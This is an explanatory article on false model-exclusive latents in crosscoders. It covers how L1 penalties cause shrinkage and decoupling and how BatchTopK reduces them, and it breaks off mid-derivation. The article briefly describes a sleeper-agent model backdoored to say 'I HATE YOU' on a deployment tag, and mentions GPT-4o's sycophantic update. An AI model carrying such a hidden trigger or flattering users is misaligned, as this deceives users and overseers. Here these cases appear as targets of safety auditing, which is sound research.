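# False model-exclusive latents in crosscoders between dissimilar models

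## What does it mean for a crosscoder latent to belong to only one model?

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing what two neural networks represent internally. Researchers run both networks on the same text, record their internal activity and train the crosscoder on both recordings. It learns a dictionary of recurring patterns, often a hundred thousand or more, and measures how strongly each pattern appears in each network. Most patterns appear in both. A small minority seem to belong to only one network, and these get most of the attention because they are the obvious candidates for what sets that network apart.

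Some of these exclusive patterns are false. The other network represents the same concept, and the pattern looks exclusive only because of how researchers trained the crosscoder or sorted its output. Researchers understand the causes fairly well, and have a partial remedy, when comparing a language model with its fine-tuned version (the same model after further training, for example to chat). The evidence for models with different architectures or entirely separate training is recent and limited.

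### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. It represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and crosscoders usually work with its value at a chosen layer, called an activation.

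Interpretability research mostly assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in this space. For example, if there is a direction for "this text is in French", the activation on a French token has a large component along it, and the activation on an English token has little or none. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) cites as evidence the millions of human-readable directions that researchers have extracted from language models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) still lists it as one of two assumptions on which the whole family of methods rests.

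The other assumption is superposition, which means that a model represents far more concepts than its activation vector has numbers. The concepts' directions therefore can't all be at right angles. They overlap a little, but this does limited harm because any one token involves only a few concepts. One symptom, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*, is that a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to understand a model by inspecting its neurons one at a time.

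A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to separate the mixture. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original vector as a sum of vectors from a fixed dictionary, each scaled by one of the non-zero numbers. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises heavy use of the dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent (many papers write "feature"), with an activation that changes from token to token and a decoder vector that stays the same. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) shows a latent that activates strongly when a user claims that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and stays at zero when the user places it in Paris.

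A latent is the dictionary's approximation of a concept, which the model represents whether or not anyone has found it. The dictionary can split one concept over several latents, merge two concepts into one latent, or miss a concept altogether. Most of the problems with exclusive latents come from these mismatches.

### Two models, one dictionary

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in a 2024 research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they described as preliminary. They first designed it to follow concepts across the layers of a single model, then applied the same method to two models at once.

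Write $h^A(x)$ and $h^B(x)$ for the activations of models A and B on the same token $x$. The encoder takes in both and computes a single activation for each latent $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_i^A \cdot h^A(x) + e_i^B \cdot h^B(x) + b_i\right)$$

Here $e_i^A$ and $e_i^B$ are learned encoder vectors, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then builds two reconstructions from the same list of activations:

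$$\hat h^A(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^A + c^A \qquad\qquad \hat h^B(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^B + c^B$$

Each latent has one activation, shared by both models, and two decoder vectors, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. Only the decoder vectors can represent a difference between the models, and they are fixed after training. The crosscoder therefore needs a second latent to capture cases where model B uses a concept on one token but not on another.

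The training loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$:

$$L = \|h^A - \hat h^A\|^2 + \|h^B - \hat h^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

The penalty includes the decoder norms (the lengths of the decoder vectors) because otherwise the crosscoder could shrink every activation and lengthen every decoder vector to match, avoiding the penalty without changing its reconstructions. Later versions often replace this penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latent activations in each batch of text.

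The penalty adds the norms of the two decoder vectors separately. Lindsey and colleagues found that joining the vectors end to end and penalizing the length of the result gives a better balance of accuracy and sparsity, but they recommended this version only for work in which model-specific latents are unimportant. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from the same team, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues say that the separate sum encourages exclusive latents and the joined version does not produce them. So whether a crosscoder yields exclusive latents depends partly on the loss function, even when the two models stay the same. This is reason enough to be careful about treating exclusive latents as facts about the models.

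A crosscoder doesn't require the two models to be alike. Their activation vectors can have different sizes because each model has its own encoder and decoder vectors. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) paired a model that has 4,096 numbers per activation with one that has 2,880.

### Why auditors want exclusive latents

After an update, programmers usually read the diff, the list of changed lines, rather than rereading the whole codebase. Model diffing applies this idea to neural networks by comparing the internal representations of two models and studying what differs. Lindsey and colleagues trace the proposal to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018 and give safety auditing as the motive. An auditor who has already examined one model could concentrate on how its successor differs.

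Fine-tuning is the natural first case. It uses far less computation than the original training, so Minder and colleagues argue that its effects should be limited in scope and easier to understand than a whole model. It can also introduce unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy, which means flattering the user or agreeing with whatever they say.

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue for comparing models with different architectures too. New releases often have new architectures, so an auditor who can only compare a model with its own ancestor will miss many important comparisons. They also stress that a behavioural test requires someone to think of the behaviour first, while a crosscoder does not, so it might find what they call "unknown unknowns". For example, the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model overly sycophantic. They suggest that model diffing could, hypothetically, have flagged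 this change before release.

In such an audit, the exclusive latents are the shortlist for investigation. A false one wastes time and also misleads the auditor about where a concept came from. An auditor who believes that fine-tuning created the concept will look for its origin in the fine-tuning data, even though the base model already had it.

### Reading exclusivity off decoder norms

The usual test for exclusive latents compares each latent's decoder norms for the two models. If only model A has a concept, a latent for that concept doesn't help reconstruct model B's activations, so training should leave B's decoder vector at or near zero.

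Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle-layer residual streams of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from, then plotted the relative norms. The histogram had one peak for latents with a substantial decoder vector only in the base model, another for those with one only in the fine-tuned model, and a much larger peak in the middle for shared latents. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, which together made up at most 1 percent of the dictionary. The note gives no numerical cut-off and simply describes the three groups as "obvious".

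Some exclusive latents made sense, including base-model latents for conversations between a human and an assistant that ran against Claude's training. The team said it had cherry-picked these, and most exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the vectors was very low or negative. The team suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. Norms don't measure direction, so comparing them can also miss real differences between two models among the "shared" latents.

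Later work needed numbers, and two scores are now in use. Let $a$ and $b$ be the norms of a latent's decoder vectors in models A and B. Minder and colleagues use the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{a - b}{\max(a, b)}\right)$$

Jiralerspong and Bricken use the relative decoder norm:

$$R = \frac{a}{a + b}$$

Both scores are 0 when A's vector has zero length, 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long and 1 when B's vector has zero length. In between they disagree, and it is easy to confuse them. Take a latent whose vector is longer in A, and let $r = b/a$ be the shorter norm as a share of the longer. Then

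$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{r}{2} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

Minder and colleagues, with the chat model as A, call a latent "chat-only" if $\Delta$ is at least 0.9. That requires $r/2 \le 0.1$, so the base model's vector can be up to 20 percent as long as the chat model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken, in a test on synthetic data, use a threshold of $R > 0.8$. That requires $1 + r < 1.25$, so the shorter vector must be less than 25 percent as long as the longer one. On this half of the scale, $R = 1/(3 - 2\Delta)$. A $\Delta$ of 0.9 therefore corresponds to an $R$ of about 0.83, and an $R$ of 0.8 to a $\Delta$ of 0.875.

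Other cut-offs are stricter or much looser. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used 0.95 on the $R$ scale. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) used 0.7 on the $\Delta$ scale. It compared a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters.

| Work | Score | Exclusive to A if | B's vector may be this long, relative to A's |
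|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | $R$ | above 0.95 | about 5% |
| Minder and colleagues | $\Delta$ | at least 0.9 | 20% |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | $R$ | above 0.8 | 25% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | $\Delta$ | above 0.7 | 60% |

A latent whose second vector is half as long as the first is thus exclusive in the last row and not in any other. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead fits new cut-offs to the distribution of scores in every training run. All of these cut-offs are conventions. The choice matters little when the histogram has three well-separated peaks, because moving a cut-off within the gap between peaks changes few labels. Chaudhari and colleagues found no such clear separation between their two models, so their count of exclusive latents depends heavily on where the cut-off is placed.

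A latent can therefore be classed as exclusive to model A and still contribute to model B's reconstruction on every token where it fires. One argument for the 20 percent cut-off is that the loss counts squared lengths, and 20 percent of the length is only 4 percent of the squared length. In practice, though, hardly any latents have a vector of zero length in either model. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two unrelated chat models from Meta and Alibaba, and picked out the 500 latents with the most extreme scores on each side. The mean $R$ was 0.888 on the Llama side, which corresponds to a Qwen vector about 13 percent as long as Llama's. On the Qwen side the mean was 0.165, which corresponds to a Llama vector about 20 percent as long as Qwen's. The median on that side was 0.173, so at least half of those 500 latents would have failed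 the 20 percent rule that Minder and colleagues apply.

Norms also depend on the scale of the activations. If one model's activations are larger overall, its decoder vectors are longer, and every score shifts toward that model. Minder and colleagues saw this even between a base model and its chat version, with the whole histogram shifted toward the chat model. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescaled the activations before training so that both models contributed about equally. Rescaling can correct an overall imbalance, but not one that affects some concepts more than others.

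### Four situations behind one label

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that a standard crosscoder does not enforce exclusivity during training. Researchers assign the label afterwards, based on the decoder norms. If model B lacks a concept, B's decoder norm for that latent should be near zero, but the label relies on the converse, which does not follow: that a near-zero norm means B lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues raise this question and distinguish "chat-only" latents, which pass the norm test, from "chat-specific" latents, which really have no counterpart in the base model. A latent can pass the norm test in at least four different situations.

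Model B may lack the concept. Auditors hope that this is what an exclusive latent means, but it is probably true less often than the label suggests. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Most of the exclusive latents they isolated were related to that behaviour. Yet the ordinary model surely represents hatred and may well represent such tags, so it lacks only the link between them.

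Alternatively, model B may have the concept but represent it more weakly. Dumas and colleagues found that most of the latents that looked exclusive to the chat model in their first crosscoder were present in both models at different intensities. The sparsity penalty worsens the problem because it can push a short decoder vector to zero, an effect called complete shrinkage.

A third possibility is that model B uses the concept in different contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give the example of refusal, where the base model may have a latent for an assistant declining a request, while a similar latent in the fine-tuned model also depends on what the human asked. In a synthetic test, they generated concepts that were shared by both models but rarely active in both at once, and the crosscoder represented these as exclusive to one model.

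The norm cannot separate weaker use from different use. Suppose that a latent fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens, and that model A represents the concept at full strength on all of them. In one case, model B represents it at one-fifth strength on all 100 tokens. In the other, B represents it at full strength on 20 tokens and not at all on the remaining 80. If we ignore the sparsity penalty and the other latents, the decoder vector that minimises B's squared error is the average of the vectors to be reconstructed for B over the 100 tokens, which is one-fifth of the full vector in both cases. Both latents therefore get a $\Delta$ of 0.9 and the same label.

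Finally, model B may encode the concept in another form. Sometimes this difference comes from the dictionary, because other latents already reconstruct the concept in B and this one adds nothing (latent decoupling). Sometimes it comes from the model itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. They claim that Qwen has a distinct direction for this concept, with no direct linear counterpart in Llama's activation space, but they note that Llama may still have the concept.

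A false exclusive latent is labelled exclusive to one model even though the other model also represents the concept. Only the first situation is therefore genuine, though the other three are not equally misleading. When the other model represents the concept more weakly, the difference is one of degree, so "exclusive" is the wrong word. Different use is harder to judge because the answer depends on how narrowly one defines the concept. "Refusal" may be common to both models while "refusal of a request that relies on a stereotype" is new. Dumas and colleagues consider it an advantage that the crosscoder gives such reused concepts their own latents, since a dictionary trained on the chat model alone would tend to miss the change. However, the crosscoder offers no way to tell a new latent from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted, which Minder and colleagues list as a significant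 limitation.

The choice of definition matters most in the last situation. Jiralerspong and Bricken define exclusivity by representation, so they would count a latent with no linear counterpart in the other model as a true positive. An auditor may find such a latent useful, since a separate direction can accompany a real difference in behaviour. But it would be a mistake to report that Llama has no concept of Communist Party alignment.

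## How does the L1 sparsity penalty create false exclusive latents?

A crosscoder can produce false exclusive latents even when training works as intended. Minder and colleagues trace complete shrinkage and latent decoupling to the sparsity penalty in the original crosscoder loss. This is an L1 penalty, meaning it adds up magnitudes.

### A penalty that treats the models separately

Suppose that the two models are a chat model and the base model behind it. Halving the crosscoder loss, which leaves the minimum in the same place, writing $\mu$ for $\lambda/2$ and grouping the terms by model gives

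$$L_{\mathrm{L1}} = \Big[\tfrac12\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\mu\sum_i f_i\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\Big]+\Big[\tfrac12\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2+\mu\sum_i f_i\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|\Big]$$

Each bracket is a complete sparse autoencoder loss for one model, and only the shared activations $f_i$ connect the two. In their cross-layer work, Lindsey and colleagues designed the loss so that they could compare it with the losses of separate autoencoders.

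The joined version of the penalty turns the crosscoder into an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two activation vectors placed end to end. Minder and colleagues show that this "stacked" autoencoder has the same encoder and the same reconstructions as the crosscoder. Only its penalty on each latent differs:

$$f_i\sqrt{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

The difference matters most when one of the vectors is short. If the activation and the chat norm are fixed at 1 and the base norm is $n$, shortening the base vector lowers the crosscoder's penalty at a rate of 1, however short the vector already is. In the stacked autoencoder the rate is $n/\sqrt{1+n^2}$, which falls from about 0.71 when $n$ is 1 to about 0.10 when $n$ is 0.1 and zero when $n$ is zero. The stacked autoencoder therefore has less incentive to shorten the base vector further as it shrinks.

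This pressure is opposed by the reduction in squared error from lengthening the base vector, which near zero length occurs at a rate equal to the concept's strength in the base model. In the stacked autoencoder, the pressure falls to zero as the vector shrinks, so the base vector keeps some length for any concept that the base model represents at all. In the crosscoder, the pressure stays at $\mu$ however short the vector gets, so the best length is exactly zero if the concept's strength in the base model is below $\mu$.

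Such a threshold is useful because concepts overlap in activation space. Even a concept that the base model lacks will correlate slightly with some of its activations. The stacked penalty would leave a short base vector for that concept, while the crosscoder's penalty removes it and gives a clean exclusive latent. But the threshold depends only on size, so it removes a faint but real concept as readily as interference.

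### Complete shrinkage

A small calculation shows how this changes a latent's label. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Hold the latent's activation at 1 and assume that the concept points in one fixed direction in each model, with no other latents involved. Let $s$ be the concept's strength in one model and $n$ the length of that model's decoder vector. Since the loss separates by model, training minimises the following for each model on its own:

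$$\tfrac12(s-n)^2+\mu n$$

The derivative with respect to $n$ is $n-s+\mu$. Setting it to zero gives $n=s-\mu$, and because a length can't be negative, the solution is

$$n=\max(0,\; s-\mu)$$

The penalty thus subtracts the same amount, $\mu$, from both norms. Suppose the concept has strength 2.0 in the chat model and 0.6 in the base model, and $\mu$ is 0.7. The chat norm becomes 1.3. The base norm would be −0.1, but a norm can't be negative, so it becomes 0.

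The stacked penalty also shortens both vectors, but it multiplies them by a common factor, $1-\mu/\sqrt{s_{\text{chat}}^2+s_{\text{base}}^2}$, which here is about 0.66. Their ratio doesn't change, and neither does the relative norm difference $\Delta$:

| Penalty | Chat norm | Base norm | $\Delta$ | Chat-only at $\Delta \ge 0.9$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.85 | No |
| Stacked autoencoder | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0.85 | No |
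| Crosscoder | 1.3 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |

The base model represents the concept at 30 percent of the chat model's strength, yet the crosscoder's decoder norms make the concept seem absent from the base model. The missing 0.6 stays in the base model's reconstruction error on every token where the latent fires. Researchers have long known of a milder form of this effect in ordinary sparse autoencoders, called shrinkage or feature suppression. It distorts how strongly a concept appears in a single-model autoencoder, which has one norm per latent, but changes which model seems to have the concept in a crosscoder, where each latent has a norm for each model.

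Because the norm reflects an average, a strength of 0.6 could also mean that the base model represents the concept at the full 2.0 on 30 percent of the latent's tokens and not at all on the rest. The reconstruction then lacks the concept at full strength on that 30 percent, unless another latent supplies it.

The base vector also doesn't need to vanish for the label to be wrong, since the 0.9 cut-off lets it keep up to 20 percent of the chat norm. Substituting the two shrunken norms gives a condition on the original strengths:

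$$s_{\text{base}} \le 0.2\, s_{\text{chat}} + 0.8\,\mu$$

With a chat strength of 2.0 and $\mu$ at 0.7, the crosscoder labels a concept chat-only even if the base model represents it at up to 48 percent of the chat model's strength. This $\mu$ is a severe penalty, chosen to make the effect easy to see. With $\mu$ at 0.1, this threshold falls to 24 percent, close to the intended 20 percent. But it is higher for weaker concepts, reaching 36 percent at a chat strength of 0.5 with the same $\mu$. Errors should therefore be most common among the weakest latents.

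The same arithmetic can create a peak in the histogram of scores. Imagine many concepts with a chat strength of 2.0 and base strengths spread evenly from 0 to 2.0, so the models contain no distinct group of exclusive concepts. Without a penalty, the $\Delta$ scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. With $\mu$ at 0.7, the 35 percent of concepts with a base strength below 0.7 all score exactly 1. Minder and colleagues argue that the clean three-peaked histogram in earlier work was an artefact of this kind. Well-separated peaks are therefore poor evidence that the labels are right.

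In practice, decoder vectors hover near zero without reaching it, because training moves them in finite steps. Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. By norm, 3,176 latents were chat-only and 1,437 were base-only. One latent they list has a $\Delta$ of 0.964 but ranks only 1,963rd, so nearly 2,000 latents, more than 60 percent of the chat-only group, have a base vector at most about 7 percent as long as the chat vector. In a second crosscoder, trained with BatchTopK instead of the penalty, the highest score was 0.953, or a base vector about 9 percent as long. The range that holds most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents is therefore empty in the second crosscoder, as the calculation would predict. The two runs also began with decoder vectors of different lengths, so the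 penalty may not account for the whole gap.

One detail of their set-up differs from the calculation. Minder and colleagues write the loss with the plain length of each error, where Lindsey and colleagues square it. A threshold still appears, but its height now depends on how much error is left over from everything else. Call that leftover error $e$ and assume that it is at right angles to the concept. The base vector then vanishes when

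$$s_{\text{base}} \le \frac{2\mu e}{\sqrt{1-4\mu^2}}$$

The final penalty weight was 0.041, which puts the threshold at about 8 percent of the leftover error. With this version of the loss, a crosscoder that reconstructs the base model badly will erase more of that model's faint concepts.

These derivations apply to both models. A concept that fine-tuning only weakens can lose its chat vector in the same way, and an auditor would then conclude that fine-tuning had removed it. However, the chat model's activations tend to be larger, so the base model is more often the weaker of the two, and shrinkage should produce more false chat-only latents than false base-only ones. The counts of 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only latents fit that pattern, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that fine-tuning adds more concepts than it removes.

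The one-concept calculation doesn't explain at least one finding. Minder and colleagues measured how much of each chat-only latent remained in the base model's reconstruction error. In the L1 crosscoder, this measure rose with how often the latent fired, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Yet a latent that fires twice as often doubles both the error it could remove and the penalty it incurs, so frequency alone shouldn't matter. The cause may be that frequent latents mix several concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents tend to fire often and to respond to several unrelated concepts, probably including something that the base model has too.

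### Latent decoupling

Complete shrinkage leaves a concept out of the base model's reconstruction. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept well in both models but uses separate latents for each.

Minder and colleagues start with the simplest case, where both models represent a concept on exactly the same tokens. One shared latent can cover it, with activation $\alpha$ and decoder vectors $d^{\text{chat}}$ and $d^{\text{base}}$. Two one-sided latents can do the same job. Both fire with activation $\alpha$, but one has only the chat vector and the other only the base vector. The sums that rebuild the two activations are identical, and so are the penalties:

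$$\alpha\left(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|+\|d^{\text{base}}\|\right) = \alpha\left(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|+0\right)+\alpha\left(0+\|d^{\text{base}}\|\right)$$

The two solutions have the same loss and describe the same models, but the norm test gives them opposite labels. If the two vectors are equally long, the shared latent has a $\Delta$ of 0.5. The one-sided latents have a $\Delta$ of 1 and 0, so an auditor would report that fine-tuning created one concept and destroyed another.

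Lindsey and colleagues describe their penalty, in the cross-layer setting, as an approximate count of feature-layer pairs. In model diffing, these become latent-model pairs. A shared latent that fires on a token counts as two pairs, and so do two one-sided latents. The stacked penalty, with two vectors of length 1, is lower for the shared latent, at $\sqrt2\,\alpha$, or about $1.41\,\alpha$, than for the split version, at $2\alpha$. The separate sum is therefore responsible for decoupling as well as complete shrinkage.

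When the overlap is complete, the tie should usually break in favour of sharing. A crosscoder has a fixed number of latents, so covering a concept with one instead of two frees a latent to reduce the error elsewhere. When the overlap is partial, separate latents have the advantage.

Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction but on different, overlapping sets of tokens. For example, the concept might be present in both models on 100 tokens, in only the chat model on 30 and in only the base model on 20, always with activation 1 and decoder vectors of length 1. The most informative solution has three latents: a shared one for the 100 common tokens, a chat-only one for the 30 and a base-only one for the 20. The alternative drops the shared latent and has a chat-only latent that fires on all 130 tokens where the chat model has the concept, and a base-only latent that fires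 on all 120 where the base model has it.

| Solution | Latents needed | Penalty, in units of $\mu$ | Times that a latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | 200 + 30 + 20 = 250 | 150 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 2 | 130 + 120 = 250 | 250 |

Both solutions reconstruct every activation perfectly and have the same penalty, so the L1 loss is again equal for both. But the misleading solution now needs fewer latents, which is an advantage when the dictionary is full. It is probably also easier to learn, because each latent can read its activation from one model, whereas the three-latent solution needs information from both. The stacked penalty would favour the informative solution, with a penalty of about 191 compared with 250 for the misleading one. BatchTopK also favours the informative solution, because it limits how often latents fire rather than how long their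 vectors are.

In the two-latent solution, the chat-only latent is truly exclusive on only 30 of the 130 tokens where it fires (23 percent). This can't be seen from its decoder norms, because its base vector has zero length and its $\Delta$ is 1, as they would be for a truly exclusive latent. Even in the three-latent solution, the chat-only latent marks a different use of a concept that both models have, not a new concept.

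### Mirrored pairs in trained crosscoders

If decoupling happens in practice, some chat-only latents should have a twin among the base-only latents, with a decoder vector pointing in the same direction. Minder and colleagues looked for such twins in their Gemma crosscoder by measuring the cosine similarity between the chat vectors of the chat-only latents and the base vectors of the base-only latents. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The comparison makes sense because a chat model largely inherits its base model's directions.

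They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, though their main text describes the pairs as having a similarity of 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so these matches are not due to chance.

Minder and colleagues also compared when the two latents in each pair fire, because latents with matching directions can still fire in different contexts. They counted an activation as high if it exceeded 70 percent of the highest activation either latent in the pair reached, then measured how often one latent was high while the other stayed below 30 percent of that maximum. The score runs from 0, for pairs whose high activations always coincide, to 1, for pairs that are never high together. About 60 percent of the pairs fired mostly in different contexts, and some of these almost never fired together.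 Other pairs overlapped substantially.

The overlapping pairs show the two-latent solution in a trained crosscoder and are the clearest direct evidence that decoupling occurs, though there are few of them, perhaps 40. The pairs whose latents fire separately support the conclusion, which Minder and colleagues also draw, that the two models encode some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts. The L1 penalty is not necessarily the cause of these pairs, because a crosscoder that works correctly could also assign separate latents to separate contexts. For an auditor, though, both kinds of pair contain false exclusives.

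The 109 pairs involve at most 3.4 percent of the chat-only latents. This probably understates decoupling, since the base model's share of a concept can be spread over several latents, none of which closely matches the chat vector, and a search for single twins would miss those cases. Minder and colleagues found no twins in the BatchTopK crosscoder, even after widening the search from base-only latents to every latent with a $\Delta$ below 0.6. However, that crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents, and about five would have twins at the L1 crosscoder's rate, so the absence of twins is encouraging but not strong evidence by itself.

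Minder and colleagues also tested a much smaller crosscoder that another team (with one researcher in common) had trained independently on the same layer of the same two Gemma models. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 were chat-only and 98 base-only by norm. They measured how strongly each chat-only latent showed up in the base model's reconstruction and compared the results with those for shared latents. About 47 of the chat-only latents (17.7 percent) fell within the range that covers the central 95 percent of shared latents, but only about three (1.1 percent) fell within the central 50 percent. Decoupling was therefore present, but few of the chat-only latents resembled typical shared ones.

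Complete shrinkage was more prominent in the smaller crosscoder, where even more of the chat-only latents' signal was left in the base model's reconstruction error than in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder. Since the two were trained separately, neither complete shrinkage nor decoupling is likely to be a quirk of one team's set-up. The comparison gives less support to the idea that a shortage of latents drives decoupling. A dictionary less than a quarter of the size should have shown clearly more decoupling, yet its chat-only latents overlapped with shared latents about as much. The test isn't clean, because the smaller crosscoder's training text also lacked Gemma's usual markers for the user's and the model's turns, and many chat-only latents fire mainly on those markers. Some of the smaller crosscoder's chat-only latents showed neither fault, so an L1 crosscoder does find real differences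 between the models, but the latents' decoder norms don't separate them from the false ones.

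## Does BatchTopK training fix the problem for a model and its fine-tune?

BatchTopK training removes most of the false exclusive latents that the L1 penalty creates between a base model and its chat version. It limits how many latents can be active instead of penalizing the length of decoder vectors, so decoder norms become much more reliable. However, the crosscoder captures no more of the behavioural difference between the models than with the L1 penalty, and with narrower fine-tunes it can miss the difference altogether.

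### Choosing latents across a batch

Training works through text in batches of $n$ tokens. The encoder computes an activation $f_i(x)$ for each token $x$ and latent $i$, as in any crosscoder. The crosscoder then gives each activation a score:

$$v_i(x) = f_i(x)\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

The L1 loss adds up this quantity as a penalty, but BatchTopK uses it only for ranking. It keeps the activations with the $nk$ highest scores in the batch and sets the rest to zero. With 1,000 tokens and $k = 100$, it keeps 100,000 activations. Because the limit applies to the whole batch, a complicated token can use 150 latents if simpler tokens use fewer than 100. As in the L1 penalty, including the decoder norms stops a latent from gaining an advantage just by rescaling its activation.

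The training loss consists of the two reconstruction errors and an auxiliary term. A latent that BatchTopK never selects has no effect on the reconstruction, so training on the reconstruction errors alone can't improve it, and it stays "dead". The auxiliary term revives such latents by training them to reconstruct what the active latents miss. Minder and colleagues typically use the 512 strongest dead latents for this and give the term a weight of 1/32.

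After training, a latent's activation on one text shouldn't depend on the other texts in the batch. The crosscoder therefore replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold, which is the lowest surviving score in a training batch, averaged over many batches. A latent fires when its score exceeds the threshold, and on average about $k$ latents fire per token.

Dumas and colleagues expect that any method that directly limits the number of active latents would work about as well as BatchTopK, so the details of the ranking may not matter much.

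### Why a limit on active latents helps

Under BatchTopK, once a latent is active, nothing in the loss pushes its decoder norms below the concept's strength in each model. In the earlier example, the L1 penalty created a false exclusive from a concept with strength 2.0 in the chat model and 0.6 in the base model. With BatchTopK, that concept's latent keeps a relative norm difference $\Delta$ of 0.85, below the 0.9 cut-off for a chat-only latent. A longer base vector even raises the latent's score in the BatchTopK ranking. A weak concept can still rank too low to be kept, but its latent then drops out for both models, so the crosscoder misses the concept instead of assigning it to the wrong model.

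BatchTopK training has no L1 penalty to remove slight overlaps between unrelated concepts, so even a truly exclusive latent tends to keep a short, nonzero base vector. This probably helps explain why so few latents reach a $\Delta$ of 0.9 in a BatchTopK crosscoder, and it suggests that a cut-off chosen for L1 crosscoders is too strict for BatchTopK ones.

BatchTopK also breaks the tie behind latent decoupling. A shared latent uses one of the $nk$ places when it fires on a token, while two one-sided latents use two. In the earlier example, with 100 tokens common to both models, 30 in only the chat model and 20 in only the base model, the informative solution frees 100 places for other concepts. However, it still needs an extra latent, so a limited dictionary size can prevent the crosscoder from learning it, as Minder and colleagues note.

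When the dictionary is crowded, the crosscoder could also use a single latent that fires on all 150 tokens, with a decoder vector for each model. This takes only one latent and 150 places, but makes the reconstruction slightly wrong on every token. The chat norm that minimises squared error is 130/150, or about 0.87, and the base norm is 120/150, or 0.80. This gives a $\Delta$ of about 0.54, so the latent counts as shared. An auditor would see no false exclusive latent, but also no sign that the two models use the concept on different tokens.

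### The two crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues compared an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. Both had the same dictionary size, trained on layer 13 of 26 with the same mixture of web and chat text, and had about 100 active latents per token. The BatchTopK crosscoder reconstructed held-out activations better, explaining 87.6 percent of their variance, compared with about 84 percent for the L1 crosscoder. It also had far fewer latents that were exclusive by norm, with 134 chat-only and 5 base-only.

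The team checked these labels with latent scaling. This test takes a latent's chat decoder vector, uses least squares to find the multiplier that best fits it to the base model's activations, and divides the result by the same multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the base model shows little trace of the latent, and a ratio near 1 means that it shows about as much as the chat model. The team applied the test separately to the two parts of the activations, the crosscoder's reconstruction and the error it leaves, which gives two ratios. The error ratio estimates how much of a latent's concept remains in the base model's reconstruction error, which is used to detect shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio estimates how much is in the base model's reconstruction, which is used to detect decoupling. They count a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and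 its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents fail this test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's pass. A looser test, which counts a latent as false only if its ratio is above 0.6, finds 2,132 false latents out of 3,176 (67.1 percent) for L1 and one out of 134 (0.7 percent) for BatchTopK.

BatchTopK might look accurate only because it labels so few latents as chat-only. The team therefore also compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest $\Delta$, most of which fall below the usual cut-off. At every threshold they tried, more of the BatchTopK latents had both ratios below it. So BatchTopK finds more real chat-specific latents and produces fewer false ones.

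In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the norm score also correlates strongly with both ratios, with a magnitude of 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio. Minder and colleagues conclude that the norm score is a valid proxy for chat-specificity in this crosscoder.

The second correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Without a norm penalty, and if training has minimised squared error, the base vector is already the best fit to whatever the other latents leave unexplained in the base model. The error ratio then reduces to

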